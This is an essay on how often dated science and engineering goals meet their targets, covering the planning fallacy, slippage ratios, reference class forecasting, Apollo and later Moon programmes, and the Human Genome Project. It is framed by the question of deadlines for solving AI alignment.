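# How often science and engineering programmes meet their target dates, and what that implies for deadlines on solving AI alignment

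## What a base rate for a dated goal is, and why plans run late

A dated goal is a publicly stated aim to reach a particular result by a set date. Governments have set such goals for landing people on the Moon and for ending diseases, companies set them for new machines, and researchers occasionally set them for discoveries. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set one for AI safety when it announced a research team to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, by July 2027 (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Superintelligence is AI much smarter than humans.

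One way to estimate the probability that a goal will be met by its target date is to study the plan, including who is on the team, how much computing power it has, and which early experiments looked promising. Another is to set the plan aside and ask how often people who announced comparable goals met their dates. There is no long list of past deadlines for aligning superintelligence, so the cases have to come from spaceflight, medicine, physics, mathematics and the earlier history of AI, and counting them takes more care than it seems to.

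### Counting which projects met their dates

The base rate for a dated goal is the share of comparable past projects that met their target dates. If 12 of 40 comparable projects met theirs, the base rate is 30%. Those 40 projects are the reference class, the cases the forecaster chose as comparable, and that choice can matter more than any later step in the forecast. Suppose 10 of the 40 were research projects and only one of those was on time. A forecaster who keeps just the research projects gets a base rate of 10%.

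A yes-or-no count treats a week's delay the same as a decade's, so it helps to use the slippage ratio as well, which is actual duration divided by planned duration. A two-year plan that takes three years has a ratio of 1.5. Organisations can make this ratio look better by rebaselining, which means replacing a missed schedule with a new official one and measuring later progress against that. Work on the North Sydney public pool began in March 2021 and was due to end in late 2022. According to Macquarie University's *About time*, the completion date then moved to July 2024, and by April 2025 the estimate was late 2025. An opening in late 2025 would mean a slippage ratio of about 2.7 on the first schedule and about 1.4 on the second.

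Some goals have no schedule worth dividing by, because nobody can tell how much of the work is left. For an old mathematical conjecture the more useful figure is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a problem still open gets solved. At a constant rate r, the chance of a solution within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). At 5% a year, then, an open problem has an 18% chance of falling within four years and a 39% chance within ten. The half-life, the time it takes for half of a set of open problems to fall, is 0.693/r, or about 14 years at the same rate. One can also run the formula backwards: an even chance of success within four years needs a hazard rate of about 17% a year. (Real rates need not be constant, of course. Better tools can raise them.)

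Unfinished projects have no completion time yet, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose one project finished in two years, another finished in three, and a third is still running after six. The finished projects average 2.5 years, but the average for all three must be at least about 3.7 years.

The made-up example below shows how much these choices interact. Its ten projects all started in the same month, and the record closes 60 months later. All figures are months from the start.

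| Project | First date | Latest official date | Working version | Full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| B | 24 | 24 | 22 | 23 |
| C | 36 | 36 | 30 | 35 |
| D | 24 | 36 | 24 | 34 |
| E | 24 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| F | 36 | 48 | 35 | 50 |
| G | 30 | 30 | none | abandoned at 28 |
| H | 36 | 48 | none | abandoned at 40 |
| I | 24 | 48 | none | unfinished at 60 |
| J | 30 | 54 | none | unfinished at 60 |

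On the strictest count, only A, B and C of the ten projects delivered the full result by the first date, so 30% were on time. If we use the latest official date instead, D and E also count, which raises the share to 50%. The share is also 50% if we keep the first date but accept a working version as success, because D and F then count. Leaving out either the two abandoned projects or the two unfinished ones changes the strictest count to three in eight, or 38%, and leaving out all four changes it to 50%. If we use the latest date, accept a working version and leave out all four, the remaining six projects were all on time.

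The strict count is mostly the right one for judging a newly announced date. A new goal is still on its first date, so it should be compared with the first dates of earlier projects. Its sponsors do not yet know whether they will give up, so abandoned projects should be included and counted as misses. An unfinished project is also a miss if its date has passed, but it cannot be scored if its date is still to come. Deciding what counts as done is harder. OpenAI specified in a footnote that solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. That is a real criterion, but it depends on the community's judgement, and two honest scorers could easily disagree in July 2027 about whether it had been met.

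### The planning fallacy

One reason plans run late is that people expect their own task to finish sooner than similar past tasks did. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that was published as a paper in 1979. They pointed out that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, however many overruns they have had.

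Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the parts of the job and the people doing it, while distributional information is about how similar cases turned out. A forecaster who relies on singular information takes what Kahneman and Tversky later called the inside view, and one who relies on distributional information takes the outside view. The inside view tends to produce dates that are too early because a delay can be likely even when each possible cause is unlikely. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. If there are twenty independent possible mishaps, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 64%. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding a margin for delay rarely fixes this because the padded estimate stays too close to the original.

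The best-known illustration comes from Kahneman's own team. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recounts that the team was writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools in the 1970s. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how much longer a finished draft would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight more years and was never used.

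The story is weak evidence because it is a single case and Fox was working from memory. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells it as a success for the outside view, but Kahneman calls the close match with the eight years a fluke that should not count in the method's favour. Kahneman's reading is more convincing. Fox's first answer deserves more attention, because it was similar to everyone else's even though Fox knew about all the other teams.

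Experiments provide better evidence. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. The interviewer asked each student for the most accurate forecast they could give of the day they would hand it in, along with best-case and worst-case dates. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a slippage ratio of 1.6. Only 30% finished by their forecast date, and only 49% by their worst-case date.

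Censoring affects these numbers too. Four students had still not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later, and the averages cover only the other 33, so the true average delay was longer. The 30% matches 11 of all 37 students; excluding the four would have raised it to 33%. Although the estimates as a group were much too early, students who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days.

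A thesis is an unusual task, so Buehler and colleagues also asked 104 undergraduates about things they meant to do that week, from writing essays to fixing a bicycle. Academic tasks took 10.7 days, compared with a predicted 5.8, and other tasks took 9.2, compared with 5.0. The students finished about four in ten tasks by the predicted time, although they had said they were at least 70% confident. Telling half of them beforehand that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which counts against the idea that they made optimistic predictions just to look good.

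In the same study, 62 students had an academic task with a deadline set by someone else. Of these, 81% met the deadline, but only 39% met their own forecast. On average the work was due in 12.9 days, and the students expected to need 5.9 but took 11.0. So people can be badly wrong about when they will finish and still finish on time, if the deadline leaves enough room. Here the work was of a familiar kind, and the deadline allowed more than twice the time the students thought they needed. The 30% from the thesis study is therefore not a base rate for deadlines in general.

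### Why people set the past aside

Buehler and colleagues had another group of students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for doing the work, 3% concerned possible future problems, and 1% concerned past problems. When the researchers asked about earlier failures to finish on time, most students could remember one, but they attributed it to causes that were more temporary and more specific to that occasion than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness. Both results fit three obstacles to using the past that Buehler and colleagues had identified beforehand from earlier research: prediction directs attention to the future, it is hard to say which past tasks were similar, and people explain old delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) describes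 a general tendency for decision makers to treat their problems as unique.

Outside observers make the opposite error. In the last experiment, 123 students each predicted when somebody else would complete a one-hour computer assignment. The people doing the assignment had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other person's record, compared with 2% of the people doing the assignment, and observers also thought much more about what might go wrong. Observers who saw only the person's plans, and not their record, still predicted 8.0 days, so an outsider's caution does not come only from knowing the history. The observers' predictions were no more accurate than those of the people doing the assignment.

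The inside-view account of why plans run late assumes that people remember earlier tasks accurately but fail to use those memories. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (2014) sets out a rival explanation, that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were and forecast accordingly. If so, written records will help planners much more than consulting their own experience will. Selection is another possible explanation, which Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) discuss alongside deception in *Time Predictions*. Suppose three teams honestly estimate four, six and eight years for the same job and a funder picks the four-year plan. That plan will probably run late even if nobody involved is optimistic by temperament.

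Another explanation for late plans is deception. Flyvbjerg argues that promoters of big public projects often understate costs and overstate benefits on purpose, because honest bids would lose to dishonest ones. If so, better forecasting methods will change little unless somebody also penalises bad forecasts. Deception can't explain every late plan, since students predicting when they would finish their theses had no funder to win over. But a publicly announced date is much more like a bid than a student's forecast is.

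People do not always underestimate how long work will take. *Self-regulation of time* (2022) notes that researchers disagree about which way people generally err, and separates predicting the day a task will be finished from predicting the hours of work it will take. The distinction seems to matter in practice. In *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) found that nine surgeons, across 759 operations, underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3% but showed no such bias about their own operating time. Fradera (2011), in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed*, reports that people also tend to overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones. Dated goals in science are large tasks with a calendar date and many other people involved, and the evidence for underestimation is strongest for tasks of this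 kind.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster first chooses a class of past cases. Flyvbjerg wants the class to be broad enough for the statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for the cases to be truly comparable, and these requirements conflict. The forecaster then establishes the full distribution of outcomes in the class, not only the average. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution and adjusts only for differences supported by evidence.

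British transport planners were the first to use this in practice, for costs, in 2004. For roads, the class was 172 completed projects, 80% of which had overrun their budgets by 32% or less. A promoter with a £100 million estimate should therefore budget £132 million to keep the risk of overrunning to one in five, or £115 million if an even chance is acceptable. The same reasoning works for dates, but a class of completed projects leaves out those that were never built, which matter most when estimating whether something will be done by a given date.

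Planners tend to return to the inside view when they adjust a base rate for their own project. Flyvbjerg would let managers use a smaller allowance only if they had evidence that they estimate better than the people behind the earlier projects. When the consultants Ove Arup reviewed the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh, its promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million. Based on the rail figures, they needed to add 57%, for a total of about £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. Arup found little justification for adding less.

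Kahneman and Tversky's formula starts from the class average and moves towards the intuitive estimate by a fraction equal to the correlation between such estimates and outcomes. Where no records exist, they suggest a rough substitute for the correlation, which is to estimate how often the expert could correctly say which of two cases will come out higher, double that share and subtract one. An expert who would be right 65% of the time gets 0.3. So if that expert's team expects to need four years and comparable projects averaged nine, the corrected estimate is 9 + 0.3 × (4 − 9), or 7.5 years. Special knowledge of the case narrows the range of uncertainty surprisingly little. It multiplies the width by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 reduces the width by only 8%. The formula also works only if every case in the class has a completion time. In Fox's class 40% had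 none, so a sensible forecast there would give the chance of never finishing and a range of completion times for projects that do finish.

Flyvbjerg says that experiments have shown the outside view to be more accurate, but the results of the computer-assignment study are more mixed. Buehler and colleagues asked some students only to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished, and this had no reliable effect. Others had to work out what date their usual habits implied and describe how events might lead there. Their average prediction and average result were both 7.0 days, and 60% finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% of students who got no such prompt. Yet the typical error on an individual forecast stayed at about two days, because some students had become too pessimistic and offset those who were still too optimistic. The students finished this assignment well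 before their usual time, so anyone who had simply copied the past would have been too pessimistic. The outside view seems to be good at correcting the average of many forecasts, but less helpful for a single project.

A base rate also needs a class of comparable cases. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukemia among the questions with little or no relevant record, where an expert can only reason from the case itself. Such a cure is a discovery goal, which needs an idea or a fact nobody has when the date is set. For an engineering goal, the governing principles are known and the remaining work is design, building and testing. As a partial remedy, Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing projects by a different quantity. Development projects in different technologies may be impossible to compare by cost but easy to compare by percentage overrun, because the overrun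 reflects how realistic planners are, and planners have much in common across fields. The slippage ratio allows the same kind of comparison for time, so a pool, a thesis and a rocket can belong to one class, as long as each planned duration was based on some knowledge of the work to be done.

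## Apollo and later dates for returning to the Moon

People cite Apollo more often than any other dated goal. On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". The Apollo 11 crew met that goal when they returned to Earth on 24 July 1969. But Apollo is only one case, and NASA has since worked towards three other dates for sending people to the Moon or Mars, without several of the advantages Apollo had.

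### How Kennedy arrived at the date

On 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit, Kennedy asked his advisers to find a dramatic space programme that the United States could win, according to the historian John Logsdon's *JFK's Moon Shot*. Feasibility was therefore a condition of the choice. A Moon landing suited the request because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any that either country had, which reduced the value of the Soviet lead. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun judged that an all-out effort could put an American on the Moon by 1967, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *The story of JFK's Moon Shot speech*. Vice President Lyndon Johnson's memo to Kennedy of 28 April, reproduced in NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*, gave 1966 or 1967.

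NASA's earlier schedule had astronauts flying around the Moon in late 1969 and landing sometime in the 1970s. The engineers had made no breakthrough since then, but they now assumed far more money. According to Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, NASA could tell Kennedy that a landing was feasible by 1967 if it was approved and adequately funded.

According to *The NASA Position*, part of a NASA history of Apollo, agency leaders advised against a strict 1967 deadline as the plan became clearer. James Webb, NASA's administrator, suggested the end of the decade instead, which gave the agency two more years for unforeseen problems. The White House agreed, and Kennedy announced the later date. By most accounts, Webb also roughly doubled his staff's cost estimate, to about $20 billion. Apollo cost about $25 billion.

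### What NASA knew in 1961

Much of the necessary knowledge already existed. Engineers could use established mechanics to calculate a path to the Moon, and chemical rockets had already put satellites and a person into orbit. The F-1 engine, five of which would lift the Saturn V Moon rocket, had been in development since the late 1950s. But in 1962 unstable combustion destroyed an F-1 on its test stand. Engineers then spent more than two years setting off small bombs inside running engines to disturb the combustion, until they had a design that became stable again by itself.

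The United States had flown only one person in space, Alan Shepard, whose flight on 5 May 1961 lasted 15 minutes. Nobody had brought two spacecraft together in orbit or shown that people could work in weightlessness for more than a week. Nobody knew whether the lunar surface would support a lander, and the astronomer Thomas Gold thought it might be covered in deep dust.

NASA ran separate projects to answer these questions while contractors were building the Apollo hardware. *Searching for Order*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Apollo spacecraft, reports that in 1965 alone the two-man Gemini capsules flew five missions, including a two-week mission with the first rendezvous in space. Three Pegasus satellites showed that tiny meteoroids near Earth were less dangerous than some had feared, and two Ranger probes sent back close-up pictures of the Moon before crashing into it. In June 1966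 Surveyor 1 landed there without sinking. NASA could settle all of these questions by building something and flying it, which is one reason to class Apollo as an engineering goal.

### Choices that saved time

In 1962 NASA chose lunar-orbit rendezvous for its Moon landings. The main ship would stay in orbit while a small lander took two astronauts down to the surface and back up. One Saturn V could launch everything, whereas the most direct method, landing the whole ship with its heat shield and the fuel for the trip home, required an even larger rocket. But under the chosen plan the crew's return depended on a rendezvous some 380,000 kilometres from home, and at the time nobody had done one even near Earth.

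In September 1963 two NASA engineers, John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, told George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, that the first landing attempt would probably come in late 1971, too late for Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline. NASA had planned to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages, then add working stages one at a time over several launches. Mueller responded to the estimate by ordering that the first Saturn V fly with all three stages working and a real spacecraft on top. That flight succeeded on 9 November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket vibrated severely and two engines shut down early, but NASA still put astronauts on the third.

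Contractors also worked in parallel. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the rocket, while North American also built the main spacecraft and Grumman built the lander. This saved years, but making the parts fit together became a problem. NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* reports that Webb often said the technical challenges were within grasp, and it describes management as perhaps the harder part.

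All of this took a great deal of money, and early. NASA's share of US federal spending in each fiscal year was:

| 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

These figures cover the whole agency, but Apollo accounts for most of the rise. Spending peaked three years before the first Moon landing, and the share had nearly halved by the time of the landing. In recent years the share has been below half a percent.

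### The margin in July 1969

On 27 January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, who were due to fly the first crewed Apollo mission the following month. The first crewed flight took place in October 1968, about 20 months late. The fire probably delayed the Moon landing by less than that, because other parts of the programme were also late. The Saturn V rocket first flew ten months after the fire, and the lunar lander made its first test flight, without a crew, in January 1968.

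When the lander for Apollo 8 wasn't ready, NASA sent the crew to orbit the Moon without one in December 1968 instead of waiting. Apollo 11 splashed down 160 days before Kennedy's deadline of the end of 1969, a margin of about 5% of the time between his speech and the deadline.

The slippage ratio was therefore 0.95 against the public date and 1.24 against the end of 1967, the latest date that NASA's original estimate allows. Apollo used about 19 of the 24 months that Webb had added, so it would have missed its deadline if Kennedy had announced the original estimate. Similarly, the students in Buehler and colleagues' study overran their own forecasts but still met their deadlines.

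The five-month margin was narrow. If Apollo 11 had failed to land but its crew had returned safely, NASA could have tried again with Apollo 12, which flew that November. But after an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 in April 1970, the next crew did not fly for more than nine months. The same accident on Apollo 10 or 11 would probably have made NASA miss Kennedy's deadline, and historians would now describe that deadline as unrealistic.

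### The later dates

On the twentieth anniversary of the Apollo 11 landing, in July 1989, President George H. W. Bush proposed returning to the Moon and then going to Mars, a plan known as the Space Exploration Initiative. In May 1990 he said Americans should be on Mars before the landing's fiftieth anniversary, in July 2019. Cost estimates ran to about $500 billion, Congress refused most of the money, and the Clinton administration dropped the plan.

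In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced the Vision for Space Exploration, which aimed to return people to the Moon by 2020 and called for a new crew capsule to carry astronauts by 2014. President Barack Obama moved to cancel the lunar programme in 2010, but development of the capsule, Orion, continued. It first carried a crew in April 2026, about 22 years after the announcement instead of the planned 10, a slippage ratio of about 2.

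In March 2019, Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land astronauts on the Moon within five years. NASA, which had been planning for 2028, adopted 2024 as the landing date for Artemis, the current programme. It then moved the official date to 2025 (announced in November 2021), September 2026 (announced in January 2024) and mid-2027 (announced in December 2024). Scientific American reported that in February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said there would be no landing in 2027 and that NASA would attempt two in 2028. According to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, the target had already slipped to 2028 by then. The Artemis III mission became a rehearsal in Earth orbit, and the first landing moved to Artemis IV. *Artemis Rewritten* (Chandra, 2026) describes the change as a way to reduce technical and operational risk.

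| Goal | Date announced | First target | Years allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | May 1961 | Moon by end of 1969 | 8.6 | met with five months left |
| Space Exploration Initiative | May 1990 | Mars by July 2019 | 29 | abandoned in the 1990s |
| Vision for Space Exploration | January 2004 | Moon by 2020 | about 17 | lunar programme cancelled from 2010 |
| Artemis | March 2019 | Moon by end of 2024 | 5.8 | missed; now 2028 |

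In 1961 NASA's administrator persuaded the White House to add two years to the engineers' estimate for the first Moon landing. In 2019 the White House moved NASA's target for returning to the Moon from 2028 to 2024. If Artemis lands a crew in 2028, it will meet NASA's original target.

Between March 2019 and February 2026, NASA's target for the landing slipped by four years, or about seven months for every year that passed. If a target of the end of 2028 kept slipping at that rate, NASA would land in late 2032. This extrapolation is crude, since the programme now has hardware that has flown to the Moon and back, carrying four astronauts on Artemis II in April 2026.

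In late 2026 NASA still officially aims to land by the end of 2028. Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026) reports that Isaacman reaffirmed the date on 23 October while acknowledging a range of challenges. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), NASA will wait for tests to show which is better before choosing between the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing. The Earth-orbit rehearsal is about three months late. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) quotes Isaacman calling a launch in summer 2027 the "best-case scenario".

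There are good reasons to doubt the 2028 date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that SpaceX's Starship had failed repeatedly in test flights, and that Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded in May 2026 and damaged the company's only launchpad. Phil McAlister, who used to run NASA's commercial space division, told the newspaper that 2028 was unrealistic. *NASA IG Raises More Questions About Readiness for Human Lunar Landings* reports that NASA's inspector general has concluded the Moon spacesuits may not be ready until 2031. A safety panel quoted in jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA's Apollo-style Artemis rejig* thought SpaceX's lander would probably not be ready within the next few years. A 2028 landing is possible, but both the lander and the suits would have to be ready sooner than these reviewers expect.

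### Why Apollo alone is misleading

If only the first date set for each goal counts, the United States has met one of four dates for sending people to the Moon or Mars. (Obama's 2010 aim of sending astronauts to orbit Mars by the mid-2030s is not due yet.) Counting each revised Artemis date separately would make the record look worse, but those dates are all forecasts of the same landing.

One in four is 25%, but four cases are too few to establish a rate, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. The cases are also not independent, since one agency ran all of them and Artemis uses a capsule whose development began under the 2004 plan. The count does rule out the inference people usually draw from Apollo, that a determined government with a clear date can be expected to meet it. Forecasters who look only at Apollo get a base rate of 100% because they have picked a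 case that is famous for succeeding.

The later programmes that aimed for the Moon should have had an easier job than Apollo. *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces a speech in which Isaacman pointed out that Apollo's engineers knew very little and had much less technology, yet went from the splashdown of Apollo 7 to the landing of Apollo 11 in nine months. He blamed institutional inertia, misplaced priorities and decades of decisions for the slower pace since. The goals had also grown from the one landing and safe return that Kennedy asked for to include a lasting presence on the Moon or a trip to Mars.

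### Whether to exclude programmes that ran out of money

The first two of the later programmes failed largely for lack of money, so they are weak evidence of whether engineers can meet a date. The 1989 initiative hardly got beyond studies. In 2009 a review committee led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, found that the 2004 plan did not fit its budget and that, with existing funding, NASA could not pay for a lunar lander until well into the 2030s, if ever.

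The objection is much weaker for Artemis. Money was short at first, when Congress gave the lander programme $850 million for fiscal 2021, about a quarter of what NASA had requested. But NASA has committed nearly $7 billion to the landers since 2019, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*. SpaceX's contract price has risen by only 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%, yet both companies have had delays and technical difficulties. Startmag's *The Artemis program is delayed* reports that SpaceX is at least two years behind its original plan. Suppliers have also been late with ordinary parts. In a September 2026 memo that Cowing (2026) published in *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA*, Isaacman describes managers going out to press suppliers for valves and actuators.

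Political decisions can also delay a programme that has money. Contracts for Artemis hardware that NASA has since cancelled had reached $5.9 billion (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA's Plan to Land on the Moon* (NOTUS) reports that staff cuts have removed 20% of the civilian workforce for the programme's main rocket, and that its managers consider staffing a possible risk to future missions. The cancellations may well be sensible, but NASA cannot recover the years it spent on the old design.

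Whether to count plans that failed for lack of funding depends on what one wants to forecast. They count when forecasting whether people will be on the Moon by a certain date, since a cancelled programme misses its date just as a technical failure would. To forecast what engineers can do with secure funding, it makes sense to leave out the 1989 and 2004 plans, which leaves Apollo and Artemis, only one of which met its date.

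The chance of meeting a date is roughly the chance that support lasts multiplied by the chance of being on time if it does. Support lasted in two of the four cases, and one of those two was on time, which again gives 25%. Evidence that a new programme's funding was 90% secure might raise the estimate to 45%. The 50% on-time rate excludes the unfunded programmes, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a programme whose funding is still in doubt.

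Technical difficulty and lack of money are hard to separate even here, because technical difficulty is one of the main reasons that money runs out. The 1989 plan failed largely because of its price, and the price was high because going to Mars is hard. Delays also expose a programme to more elections. Lambright, in *Managing America to the Moon*, calls it remarkable that Apollo kept its political support long enough, and notes that government programmes now struggle to keep momentum beyond a single presidential election. The Cold War helped sustain support for Apollo, and Johnson, who had recommended the landing to Kennedy, was president from November 1963 until six months before it happened. Bush's Mars date would have needed the support of five presidents in a row.

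## The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is the best-known goal in biology with a target date. The international effort, led by the United States, aimed to find the sequence of human DNA, which is the order of its roughly three billion chemical units, called bases. Its leaders expected to finish in 2005 and announced completion in April 2003. Unlike the later Moon programmes, it kept its funding and finished early, although how early depends on which start date one uses and what counts as a complete sequence.

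### The goal in 1990

In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a project lasting about 15 years and costing about $200 million a year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE), which ran the American side, adopted both figures. Their first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), lists "the complete sequence of human DNA" among the goals. The plan covered fiscal years 1991 to 1995, so the 15 years ran from October 1990 to September 2005.

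Congress had funded genome research since fiscal 1988, but James Watson, the first head of the NIH programme, declared that the project would officially start in 1990, according to The Business of Government's *Managing "Big Science"*. If we count from the beginning of fiscal 1988 instead, the project took about 15 and a half years, which is on time but not early.

The 2005 target date depended on a large fall in the cost of sequencing that nobody could guarantee. By 1990 laboratories had sequenced slightly more than five million bases of human DNA, or about 0.2% of the total. Each finished base cost $2 to $5, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, while the budget for the entire project was about $3 billion. NIH and DOE therefore put mapping first, and decided not to sequence even one whole human chromosome until the cost fell well below 50 cents a base. They warned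 that improving the existing methods might not reduce the cost enough.

At this stage "finished" meant only that a laboratory had adequately confirmed the sequence's accuracy. In 1996 researchers from the major sequencing centres met in Bermuda and agreed on a stricter definition that allowed no gaps and at most one error per 10,000 bases, according to *Establishing standard definitions for genome sequences* (2009).

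### What the five-year plans promised

Researchers first needed maps of markers along the genome so they could put short pieces of sequence in order. A genetic map shows how often parents pass on two markers together (markers one centimorgan apart are separated 1% of the time), while a physical map gives the distance between markers in bases. The first plan called for both maps by 1995.

The genetic map was a year early, but the physical map fell behind. The second plan, *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins and Galas, 1993), moved the physical map's date to 1998 and dropped the target of supporting 600 trainees a year as unattainable. Funding in 1993 was $171 million, compared with a projected need of $219 million. Collins and Galas estimated that sequencing technology alone would need $100 million a year for the project to finish by 2005.

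The third plan, in October 1998, brought the final date forward to the end of 2003, the year of the fiftieth anniversary of the double helix's discovery. When the plan came out, the centres had finished only about 6% of the human sequence.

| Target | First date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map, markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart | 1995 | 1-centimorgan map in September 1994 |
| Physical map, markers about 100,000 bases apart | 1995 | new date of 1998, met by October 1998 |
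| Sequencing at 50 cents a base | 1995 | about 50 cents at large centres in October 1998 |
| Capacity of 50 million bases a year | 1998 | 90 million |
| 80 million bases in total, all species | 1998 | 291 million |
| Working draft of the human sequence | end of 2001 | June 2000 |
| Capacity of 500 million bases a year at 25 cents | 2003 | 1,400 million at under 9 cents in November 2002 |
| Human sequence | 2005 | April 2003 |

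The Human Genome Project beat its later deadlines, but its physical map was up to three years late against its first target date, a slippage ratio of up to 1.6. This delay contradicts the claim by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, in *The Human Genome Project*, their account of running it, that the scientists involved beat every deadline. The map looks punctual in the official record because the 1993 plan reset its target date.

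### Why sequencing could follow a schedule

Managers could measure sequencing progress by counting bases. Weekly reports listed how many finished bases each centre had deposited in the public database, and the project had arrangements to reassign work if a centre fell behind. The centres could also work in parallel, since a team sequencing chromosome 22 didn't have to wait for results from chromosome 7. Once managers knew the cost per base, they could work out how much sequence a budget would buy.

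The time left to finish sequencing is roughly the number of bases remaining divided by yearly capacity. By October 1998, the project had finished 6% of three billion bases, leaving 2,820 million. At the existing capacity of 90 million a year, the rest would have taken another 31 years. Doubling capacity would have cut that to about 16 years, and the planned 500 million a year to less than six.

Repeated doubling makes a much bigger difference. If the centres had produced 90 million bases in the first year and doubled their output each year after that, they would have produced 90 + 180 + 360 + 720 + 1,440 = 2,790 million in five years, nearly the whole remainder. More than half of that would have come in the final year. The actual outcome was quite similar. The project finished four and a half years later, and capacity had reached 1,400 million bases a year by November 2002.

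The slow start was therefore a poor guide to when the project would finish. In May 1998, halfway through the 15 years, the centres had finished about 4% of the genome, and at that average rate they would have completed it around 2180. But nobody could count on the doublings. Collins and colleagues recall that attempts to increase output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed.

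The increase came from automation, better enzymes and dyes, and machines that separated DNA fragments in thin capillaries. The machines performed poorly for their first few months in 1999. These advances improved a sequencing method from the 1970s, so the project could read most of the genome without a new principle. To that extent it was an engineering goal, although its planners could not be sure of that in 1990.

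### Celera and the June 2000 draft

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for $300 million. He planned to skip the mapping stage by breaking up all the DNA at random, sequencing the fragments and using a computer to join them where they overlapped. The public project worked from larger pieces of DNA whose positions it had already mapped.

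Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded about a third of the public sequencing, said it would double its support. Collins proposed producing a rough draft by the end of 2001 and concentrated about 85% of the work in five centres. In February 1999, when the centres had sequenced less than 15% of the genome, he proposed moving the draft up another 18 months, to spring 2000. That required a roughly tenfold increase in output within months. By January 2000 the centres together were sequencing 1,000 bases a second, about as many as the best laboratories had sequenced in a day in the mid-1980s.

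The two groups announced their drafts together on 26 June 2000 and published them in February 2001, within Celera's three-year target. The public draft covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome and had about 150,000 gaps, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the NIH institute that Collins led. If the goal had been only a draft, the project would have been five years early.

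Competition clearly brought the draft forward, but its effect on the final date is harder to judge. Celera's sister company sold the new sequencing machines to both sides, and some centre directors had been asking for a faster pace since the mid-1990s. Collins had met several of them in December 1997, before Celera existed, to discuss accelerating the project. The public project would probably have sped up without Celera, though perhaps not by as much.

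### What the 2003 sequence left out

On 14 April 2003 NHGRI announced that the project had met all its goals more than two years early. It had cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the expected $3 billion. USINFO's *National Leaders Hail Completion of Genome Project* (2003) quotes a declaration by the leaders of six countries that the scientists had decoded "all the chapters of the instruction book of human life". The sequence had fewer than 400 gaps and covered about 99% of the gene-containing regions, but only about 92% of the whole genome.

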